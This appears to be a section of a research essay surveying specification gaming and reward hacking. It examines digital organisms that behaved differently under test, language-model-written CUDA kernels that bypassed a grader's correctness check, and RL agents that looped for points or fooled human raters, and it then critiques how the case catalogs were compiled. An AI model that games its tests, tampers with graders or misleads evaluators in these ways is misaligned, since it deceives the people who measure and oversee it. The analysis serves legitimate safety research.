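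Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. His earlier methods had used a brief trial to predict how an organism would behave later. Because the new method measured replication in the main environment, an organism could no longer pass by behaving differently in a trial.

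This is an early case of a system behaving differently under test. Such behaviour requires only an advantage for systems that pass, and either some difference between the test and ordinary operation or some randomness in the behaviour. Recognising the inputs, as Lehman and colleagues call it, can be as simple as a branch in the program that runs one instruction for one set of inputs and another for all others.

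### Shortcuts in a sequence and in a tournament

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune found a similar shortcut in an experiment on memory. Neural networks often lose what they have learned when they learn something new, and the researchers wanted to evolve networks that avoided this. They presented each network with a series of objects, rewarding it for eating food and punishing it for eating poison. They changed at random which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution could not build the answers in and each network had to learn them during its lifetime.

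The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input about the objects. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could act correctly from its most recent reward alone, treating the next object as poison if the last one was food, and as food if the last one was poison. The researchers had varied which objects were food between generations but had overlooked the order in which the objects appeared. Randomising the order solved the problem, because the rule was then right only half the time.

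In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network. Its move encoding allowed an enormous range of coordinates, so it could place a mark extremely far from the other marks.

Evolution favoured networks that made such a move straight away, because they won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A square board that reaches a mark one million places away both horizontally and vertically has about a trillion squares. At one byte per square, that takes a terabyte, far more memory than any student's computer had in 1997.

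The move was legal on the infinite board, so this strategy did not depend on an error in the game, unlike the impossible swimming in Sims's simulator. It exploited a weakness in the opponents, which stored the whole board when they could have stored only a list of occupied squares. Forfeits counted as wins under the tournament's rules, so the network succeeded without learning anything about getting five in a row, which was presumably the skill the class wanted.

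### When language models write the candidates

GenProg could only delete code or copy what was already in the program. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used language models to write the candidate programs, while keeping the cycle of scoring, selection and variation. A language model can write new code, which makes both good solutions and loopholes easier to find.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced such a system in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do much of the arithmetic in machine learning. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The evaluation checked both the speed of each kernel and whether it gave the right answer.

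Outsiders could not reproduce the speeds. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on Hackster, quotes Sakana's acknowledgement that its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check through a memory exploit in the evaluation code. GenProg's patched php had likewise interfered with its own grading, and in both cases people outside the project publicised the fault.

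Later kernel-writing systems prevent the model from altering the grader. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning rather than evolution, cites the problems with Sakana's system and protects its checking and timing scripts with file permissions. It also blocks the model from calling existing high-level operations instead of writing a kernel, a shortcut that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists among common patterns of reward hacking. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the agents may edit only the kernel, while the tests and reference answers stay fixed.

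Protecting the grader does not help if the task is badly designed. Sakana's researchers documented this in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their system shows a language model up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompts it to write a better one. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems, the average speedup was 3.13 times. After the researchers removed the tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49.

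One of their two examples of what they call cheating kernels ran 51 times faster than PyTorch at multiplying a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version multiplied all the zeros too. If the diagonal matrix has N rows and the other matrix has M columns, that takes N²M multiplications when NM are enough. The kernel skipped the zeros, as any competent programmer would, so most of its advantage came from being compared with wasteful code.

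The other kernel was 124 times faster. Its task was a long calculation that, near the end, applied a function called softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, and for a list with only one number x it gives

eˣ / eˣ = 1

The result is 1 whatever the earlier steps produce, so the kernel skipped them and used 1 in the later steps. More test inputs would not have exposed this, because the answer is correct for every input. The shortcut would be useful to someone who needed exactly this calculation. It is specification gaming only because KernelBench's designers wanted to measure how well a model can speed up the long calculation, and their task made most of that calculation unnecessary.

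Most of the tasks that Lange and colleagues removed failed their criteria only because the comparison program was inefficient, so the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 does not mean that half the speedup came from wrong answers. The lower figure depends partly on the judgement of the language model they used to identify those tasks.

Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting conditions. To save hardware time, they had language models check each kernel for errors before it was run. In trials on balanced sets of 30 kernels, these checkers were right 82% of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80% about its use of memory and 73% about whether its numerical results were correct. The system therefore still runs the kernels that pass these checks and compares their output with PyTorch's.

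## Game-playing and robot-control agents that exploited scores and physics

Researchers who train an agent to play a video game rarely have to invent a fitness function, because they can use the game's score. Dharna and colleagues point out that game designers refine their scoring over years to guide human players, but that a score that guides people well can still mislead a learning algorithm. They divide the resulting failures into flawed rewards, which researchers fix by changing what they reward, and flawed simulated worlds, which researchers fix by changing the world. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and their flawed-reward category includes cases in which a human judge misread the agent's behaviour. Those cases are better kept separate, since the remedy was to help the judge see what the agent was doing.

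### Points that did not measure progress

Most people take the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an RL agent that the company trained on this score. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

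The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle and timed its turns to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Clark and Amodei add that the loop scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. The 20% figure does not establish this, because it is relative to typical human play, not the best possible race. They do not publish the scores or the number of players. One can calculate whether circling earns more reward than finishing from how quickly the targets return and how steeply training discounts later rewards.

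Whether an agent exploits a scoring rule also depends on the course. Dharna and colleagues think that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. A scoring rule that is harmless on one course can therefore be useless on another, and nobody can predict this from the rule alone.

Later retellings changed a detail that affects the diagnosis. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward that the agent received for hitting green blocks along the track. In OpenAI's account, nobody added a reward to help the agent learn, and the points were simply the game's own score. Researchers know how to design shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, a kind they call "potential-based". But that technique protects a correct main reward, and OpenAI mentions no reward for finishing that it could have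 protected. (Dharna and colleagues, for their part, call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents.)

Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies besides designing rewards more carefully. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could rate the agent's attempts, and even a little feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, since racing games usually reward finishing.

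Inferring a game's reward from experience with other games could also go wrong. An agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also give high values to situations that correspond to no sensible goal. Human players know the goal of a race without being given a reward. Language models might know it too, and researchers have since given them versions of the boat race.

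In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark, each soldier in a small army was a separate RL agent, and the agents earned reward for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. The shields of one alien race, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have killed, waited for the shields to recover and damaged them again. For example, an army that immediately killed an enemy with 50 points of health and 50 of shield would earn 100 points, but it could earn another 50 each time it let the shield recover and depleted it again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

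Peter Whidden designed an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching new screens. His program compared each screen with those it had stored and gave a reward if none was a close match. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing screens different enough to count as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

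A target, a damaged shield and an unfamiliar screen are reasonable signs of progress if an agent can collect the reward for each only once. The designers wrongly assumed that agents would use up these rewards as they progressed. Goodhart's law is a poor guide to this mistake because it predicts only that a measure will fail when it is optimized. Designers can check for the mistake more specifically by asking which rewards an agent can collect repeatedly.

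Unlike agents that learn by trial and error, Tom Murphy VII's 2013 program for playing Nintendo games took its objective from a short recording of human play. It looked for values in the console's memory that tended to rise during the recording, such as the score or the position in a level. It then tried sequences of button presses and kept the ones that raised those values. This worked well on the first level of Super Mario Bros. In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly, because dropping a piece earns a few points immediately while clearing a line takes planning. Just before the stack reached the top and ended the game, the program paused the game and never resumed it.

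The pause button is an ordinary control, so the program did not exploit a bug. Every alternative to pausing led to a loss, and a paused game cannot be lost. Murphy's objective compared the values in memory before and after a move and did not require the game to continue. He presented the working program at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference.

### Two ways to score at Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports two strange ways of playing the game. The learner was an evolution strategy, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that dates from the 1970s, although the case often appears in discussions of reinforcement learning.

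The algorithm started from a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round it generated 798 variants by adding random noise to those numbers, and each variant played one game. It then moved the network towards the 50 variants with the highest scores:

θ′ = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where θ and θ′ are the network's numbers before and after the update, εᵢ is the noise that produced the variant in i-th place, σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights wᵢ fall with rank and add up to 1. With the published weights, the winner counts for about 8% of the update, whether it won by ten points or by a million. The algorithm never has to work out which of a game's thousands of moves earned the points. If a variant stumbles on a lucrative sequence, the whole variant moves up the ranking.

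The researchers also let each game continue after the player's first death, so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several lives. In one strategy it learned, the agent baited an enemy by waiting at the edge until the enemy was next to it, then jumping off so that the enemy followed. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain another life, so it could repeat this indefinitely instead of completing the level.

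If that is right, the game may have worked as its programmers intended, and the mistake was using its score as the objective. Lehman and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. That would make it a simulator exploit. Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-wrote this later account, so it may be a correction, but it does not explain the change.

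The other strategy certainly used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, and the cubes began to blink while the agent gained points rapidly until the researchers' time limit ended the game. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter goes up to only 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

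The agent could not do this reliably. One of three training runs produced the network that used the bug, and 22 of that network's 30 evaluation games ended with low scores. Its average over the 30 games was 263,242. If none of the 22 low scores exceeded 10,000, the other eight games must have averaged between 960,000 and 987,000, which agrees with the reported record. The average is therefore misleading, since the network apparently never scored near it in any single game.

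The researchers did not know why the game behaved this way. BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade machine. He thought the behaviour looked wrong but doubted it would occur in the arcade version. Programmers therefore probably introduced the bug when they adapted the game for the Atari console, and it had gone unnoticed for decades because no human player had reason to try that sequence of moves.

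Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the exploits among their contributions, as evidence that evolution strategies find solutions other algorithms miss. As with the flipped Lego brick, this is fair if the aim is only to test the algorithm. But researchers also use Atari scores to compare how well agents play, and a score 40 times the previous record is not evidence of skill if the agent never got past the first level.

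Some agents in these experiments performed poorly without gaming the specification. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the evolved agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The search got stuck on this strategy even though better play would have scored higher. In Alien, by contrast, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and waited where enemies appeared, to collect the points for killing them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues connect such behaviour to their decision not to clip rewards. Many RL researchers clip rewards, meaning they cap the size of each one, to stabilise learning. Without a cap, a few large rewards can draw an agent away from the main goal of the game.

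### Surfing in a game of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI investigated whether competition alone could lead agents to use tools. They trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

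The reward depended only on who could see whom, so agents received nothing for touching a box or a ramp. At each step, every hider received +1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise. Seekers received the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

| Stage | Games played by then (approximate) | New behaviour |
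|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers push ramps to the shelters and climb in |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

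The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues put the fourth stage at 132 million games. They had expected that stage to be the last because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool.

But a locked ramp is still a ramp. The seekers brought a box to it, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena, looking over the walls as they went. The team called this "box surfing". It was possible because of how the researchers had defined movement. A person who stands on a crate and pushes against it exerts a force F on the crate and receives an equal force in the opposite direction, so for the person and crate together

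F − F = 0

and they do not drive themselves across the floor. The simulated agents were spheres without legs. Their movement action applied a force directly to the body, whether or not it was touching the ground, and nothing received an opposite push. Grabbing tied the agent to the box beneath it. Agent and box therefore accelerated together at

a = (F − f) / (m₁ + m₂)

where f is the friction under the box and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the agent and the box. The physics engine did not have to miscalculate anything for this to happen. In Sims's swimming creatures the error was in the arithmetic of motion, whereas here the researchers had given the agents an ability that no walking animal has.

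Other exploits did depend on the engine. OpenAI writes in its post on the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. In its video clips, hiders exploit collisions between objects to force ramps out of the arena, and seekers launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Some hiders took a box as a shield and ran away from the arena for good. The published rules include a 10-point penalty for straying too far outside the play area, which removes the advantage of running away.

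It is harder to say whether surfing is specification gaming. The seekers did find the hiders under the only rule they had been given, and the hiders learned to counter surfing. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing and found it exciting. Surfing also added two stages to the competition, and the purpose of the experiment was to produce new stages. Surfing could therefore be compared to AlphaGo's move 37.

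Box surfing differs from AlphaGo's move 37 because it would disappear in a simulator where agents had to push against the ground to move, whereas move 37 is as good on a wooden board as on a computer. Baker and colleagues present hide-and-seek as a way to get "physically grounded" skills that are relevant to humans, and surfing is neither. They list it, alongside running away with a box, among "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent. Surfing is therefore a simulator exploit and counts as specification gaming against their stated aim, although it also gave them good evidence that competition keeps producing new strategies.

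An odd way of moving can also be legitimate. In a 1996 experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to control a simulated robot arm when a fault in the simulator disabled its main motor. The arm could no longer turn towards distant targets, but it still reached them by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot a little each time. The fault only made the task harder, and the solution relied on inertia, which real machines can also use.

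Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits are relevant outside simulators because they result from false assumptions about how the world works, which designers also make about the real world. Their example is a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Similarly, a system for directing traffic might exploit a security flaw in the road network's software if its designers had assumed there was none. The traffic system is hypothetical, but Sakana's kernels exploited a memory flaw in real evaluation software. Exploits that depend on a simulator's unrealistic physics are different, because an agent that has learned to surf on boxes will fail on a real floor.

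### An agent trained inside its own predictions

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate a version of the shooting game Doom. The network learned from recorded play to predict what the agent would see next, so they did not program the simulator's rules by hand. They trained a small controller in this simulation, then tested it in the actual game. The controller had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

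In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the predicted monsters from firing at all. Ha and Schmidhuber explain in the conference version of their work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), that the predictions were accurate for situations like those in the recordings, so a controller could do well by steering into unfamiliar situations where they were wrong. Krčah or Feldt could in principle have found every fault in their measures and simulators by reading the code, but nobody can read a learned model this way, and its errors occur where there is the least data to reveal them.

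To fix this, they made the predictions less certain. The model predicted a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controlled how widely it sampled from them. At a very low temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic and never introduced fireballs into a scene that had none. Controllers trained at that setting usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the simulation, but in the real game they did worse than a controller that acted at random, which averaged 210.

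The controllers got this perfect score without exploiting anything, although people often cite it as an exploit. The monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so any behaviour scored well and training did not favour dodging. The controller that suppressed the fireballs by its movements is a better example of specification gaming, because its score depended on what it did. Raising the temperature made such policies harder to find, because the model no longer made the same mistake every time. Raising it too far made the predicted game so erratic that the agent learned nothing, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to find a useful setting by trial and error.

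### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Six months after recommending human feedback as a remedy for the boat race, OpenAI published an experiment in which human feedback was the source of the error. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to the goal. As in the training of language models with human feedback, a reward model then supplied the agent's reward. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

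P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it assigns to everything that happens in each clip. If people keep preferring one kind of clip, training raises the reward for whatever that clip contains.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters saw a flat image from one fixed viewpoint, where a hand well in front of an object can look much the same as a hand around it. Placing the hand in front is far easier to learn because it requires no contact.

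The fault was in what the raters could see, since the physics was sound and the agent did not interfere with the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for human error by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. That helps with slips of attention, which cancel out over many comparisons. An illusion misleads every rater in the same direction, so more ratings from the same camera would only have made the reward model more confident in the wrong judgment. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", but this need not imply an intent to deceive, because the illusion only had to win comparisons to be rewarded.

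OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy to judge. Like Hodjat's check on his suspiciously short program, the lines gave the judges a second source of information. But somebody first had to notice that the hand was not touching the object, which was much easier in a simulation with one object in view than it would be in a complicated task.

The same method also worked as Clark and Amodei had hoped. It taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The backflip looked better than one trained on a reward that the researchers had spent two hours writing. In Seaquest, agents trained on human preferences learned to value oxygen, which the evolved agents had run out of. In Q\*bert, though, they did not get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that clips of a second or two from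 that game are confusing and hard to judge.

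## How the catalogs were compiled and what a collection of cases can show

Most of the cases described so far are well known because researchers went looking for them. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories from their own experiments, while Victoria Krakovna merged existing lists. Neither method could measure how often specification gaming happens, although people have cited both catalogs as if they showed this.

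### How the two catalogs were made

Researchers in digital evolution had shared these stories for years, mostly at conferences and within their own groups. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. The people who sent the selected submissions became co-authors, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

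The collection has four groups: fitness functions that measured the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exposed, solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and resemblances to living things. The first two groups contain most of the specification gaming but only 11 of the paper's 27 titled entries. The other entries include an evolved table that was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades. Citing the paper as 32 cases of specification gaming therefore overcounts them.

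Which group a case belongs to also depends on judgement. In one experiment, digital organisms earned fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost some by stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues present this as an elegant, valid solution. But a fixed count works only on a trail of that length, and a researcher who wanted organisms to follow any trail might have called it an exploit.

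Krakovna announced her list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She combined collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others in one spreadsheet, and invited readers to submit cases through an online form. The list had 30 examples in April 2018 and around 60 two years later. She included only behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and left out results that were merely surprising.

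Krakovna credited the earlier compilers and the contributors with the hard work, and estimated that she had spent ten hours in total on the list by the time it had about 50 cases. That is about 12 minutes per case, enough to check a summary against the definition but not to investigate whether the original report was right.

A copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, from 2021 or later has 62 entries, though Krakovna may have added more since. The oldest cases involve Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that predates Sims's creatures. It won a fleet-building game two years in a row by exploiting the rules, for example by spending its whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships.

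Only one of the 62 entries concerns a language model. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write text that people would rate highly when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text it should have discouraged. The researchers said the model wrote fluent obscenities instead of nonsense because the same error reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. This fits the definition of specification gaming, but the model did not have to find a loophole, because the reward directly favoured the wrong text.

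The two catalogs differ on at least one case. Lehman and colleagues classify Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on the quirks of one chip, as a valid solution, but the spreadsheet lists it as specification gaming. The spreadsheet also includes a simulated runner that learned to hop and dive, which could equally be an odd but legitimate way to run.

### What the cases establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a reasonable-looking score can fail in a particular way. A collection can also show that such failures do not depend on one algorithm or simulator. The spreadsheet covers evolutionary algorithms, RL agents and planning programs, and some of its cases took place in the physical world. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A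 Lego robot was rewarded for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or go forward. It learned to reverse along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the track around a curve.

Collecting cases also makes repeated mistakes visible. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal, earning reward on each approach. A penalty for moving away equal to the reward for approaching would have made a full circle worth nothing. A year later, Ng and colleagues described a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it. In 2016, OpenAI's boat went around its lagoon for much the same reason. The remedy was already known, but researchers who choose a ready-made game score may not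 think of it as a reward that needs checking.

The variety of the cases is much more informative than their number, which depends on how the compiler divided the material. The spreadsheet's 62 entries include three on Sims's creatures and three on Tom Murphy's Nintendo program, but only one covering all four exploits from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Another compiler could have divided the same material into 50 entries or 70. The two catalogs are also not independent, because 14 of the spreadsheet's entries came from Lehman and colleagues.

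Even an agreed count would not give a rate. Suppose that

C = N × g × r

where C is the number of cases in a catalog, N is the number of projects in which specification gaming could have occurred, g is the fraction in which it did occur, and r is the fraction of those that reached the catalog. A catalog supplies only C. If there were 10,000 projects, to take an invented number, 60 cases could mean that 0.6% of them produced gaming and every case was collected. They could equally mean that 60% did and only one case in a hundred was collected.

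Lehman and colleagues give good reasons to think that r is small. Researchers tend to regard surprise as too subjective for a scientific paper, the exploit is often irrelevant to the question they were studying, and reviewers expect to read about the final, successful experiments. A team that fixes its fitness function and starts again may never mention the first attempt. Lehman and colleagues think that selecting for something unintended is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. They have the experience to judge this, but they collected their cases by asking for surprising stories, and the replies cannot confirm it.

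The value of r also varies by kind of case. An agent that sets its boat on fire makes a better story than one that gains 2% from a rounding error, so catalogs probably overrepresent spectacular failures. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* reports that recent attention brought the list a number of new submissions. The growth from 30 cases to 60 therefore does not show that agents were gaming their specifications more often.

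People have not always kept to these limits when using the catalogs. Krakovna and colleagues themselves call the behaviours "common" in the sentence that introduces their 60 examples. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites their article for the claim that many RL agents trained on hand-written rewards learn to reward hack. The catalog supports that claim if "many" means dozens of known agents, but not if it means a large share of such agents.

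Estimating the share of results that are exploits requires examining the successes and ordinary failures as well. Qi and colleagues did this by checking every patch that GenProg had accepted, but their result applies to one program on one set of defects. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey would give a better idea of how common such surprises are, but it would miss exploits that nobody noticed.

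### Hindsight and retelling

Once someone has explained a loophole, it is hard to believe that a competent designer could have missed it. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. They ask readers to allow for this bias and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise.

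A designer's surprise shows only that this designer did not foresee the exploit, and nobody recorded what other experts would have predicted beforehand. Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, although even they get comical results when they first try a new simulation. Someone with more practice could therefore probably have foreseen some of these failures.

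Cases also change as people retell them. Ellefsen and his colleagues evolved networks that learned which objects to eat, in an experiment on forgetting. The spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* describes these networks as classifiers of edible and poisonous mushrooms that ignore their input images. The spreadsheet also says that GenProg learned to delete the files containing the correct output, although selection could not have favoured the deletion. Both changes make the cases neater and closer to the lesson people want to draw from them.

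Some entries were never well documented. One, based on a tweet, concerns a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner whose owner connected it to a neural network, rewarding it for speed and penalising it for setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Another, based on a comment on the website Hacker News, concerns an image classification algorithm that supposedly worked out the images' labels from where they were stored on the hard drive. Both stories are plausible, but neither includes enough detail to check. The spreadsheet does include a warning that one supposed bug, a reappearing key in the game Montezuma's Revenge, may be an intentional feature.

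Moving a case to another catalog can change its apparent significance. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems, includes OpenAI's boat race as *Incident 65*. According to the entry, OpenAI "developed and deployed" a system that harmed OpenAI, and an automatic classifier has labelled the failure as post-deployment. But the boat race was a research experiment in a video game, which OpenAI published as a demonstration. Anyone who used these labels to count failures of deployed systems would include it.

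### The network that probably never learned to detect the weather

A well-known cautionary tale about machine learning may describe something that never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs. The network classified the original set of photographs perfectly, including ones it had not been trained on, but failed on photographs the army took later. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

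Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original report and describes the search in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He found dozens of versions but no primary source, and the versions that cite a source cite another retelling. Depending on the version, the experiment took place in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the tanks were American, Russian or made of plywood. Sometimes the weather is reversed, and in a version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the difference was in how the film had been developed.

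The tank story may have started as a question from the audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in photographs. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had tested this.

Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who published a paper on tank recognition in 1964. If so, Fredkin's explanation was probably wrong, since an earlier report from the same project describes processing the images in a way that removed their overall brightness. The army then classified the project's final reports, so its researchers could not publish results that might have answered the rumour. In 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in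 an article, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he told it again in a book that year.

The link to Kanal and Randall is a conjecture, because Fredkin did not name the speaker, and not finding a source does not prove that no such experiment took place. But the contradictions leave little reason to believe any particular version. Branwen also gives a more recent example of a lost qualification. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to test whether people would notice the fault. A 2017 article presented it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing.

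Branwen recommended replacing the tank story with real examples, and the list he attached to his article became one of the main sources for Krakovna's spreadsheet. Unlike the tank story, many of the cases in the catalogs can be traced to a paper, a video or a named experimenter. The AI Incident Database nevertheless has an entry for the tank story, called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and the report filed under it is a copy of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which argues that the events never happened.

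### Two objections to the catalogs

Krakovna found that a list of 50 examples of specification gaming was more persuasive than a single example, to which people often responded that the designer could simply close the loophole. She argued that 50 loopholes do not look obvious in hindsight the way a single one does, and that closing them one at a time does not scale.

Krakovna's reply is only partly convincing. The 50 loopholes came from dozens of different tasks, so no designer had to close them all. NERO's developers needed only one repair to stop their robots from climbing walls, and Sims got real swimming and jumping after fixing a few faults. Projects in which one repair was not enough support her view better. Krčah's second measure of jumping failed as badly as his first, and Ofria's organisms evolved a way around his improved test.

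The list shows that designers in many fields found their loopholes only after a system had exploited them. This does little harm in a simulator, because the designer can watch the result and run the experiment again. It is much more serious when a system's first serious exploit does real damage, or when its exploits are hard to see. The catalogs contain few such systems, so they cannot show how often such exploits would occur.

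Others object that nothing is wrong with an agent that exploits a benchmark, since the exploit shows how well it optimises. Krakovna and colleagues largely agree, as they did about the flipped Lego brick, and blame the specification instead of the learning algorithm. But they argue that better algorithms would need better specifications, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, and the weaker one could then end up closer to what the designer wanted.

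This answers the objection in principle, since an algorithm can be excellent and still produce a useless result. But testing the claim that stronger optimisers game their specifications more requires varying capability while keeping the reward the same. The catalogs cannot provide that test, because their cases differ in algorithm, task and reward all at once.

### What researchers expected from 2016 to 2020

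Some of the people who documented these cases also predicted how the problem would develop. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed reward hacking six months before Amodei and Clark published the boat race case. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. The robot might switch off its vision, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who could tell it about new messes.

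"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several sources of reward hacking. An agent may observe its goal only partially, as a cleaning robot does when it judges an office by what its camera shows. Complicated systems offer more opportunities for a hack, and a reward that refers to an abstract concept is hard to define precisely. The list also includes Goodhart's law and self-amplifying feedback. The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal directly.

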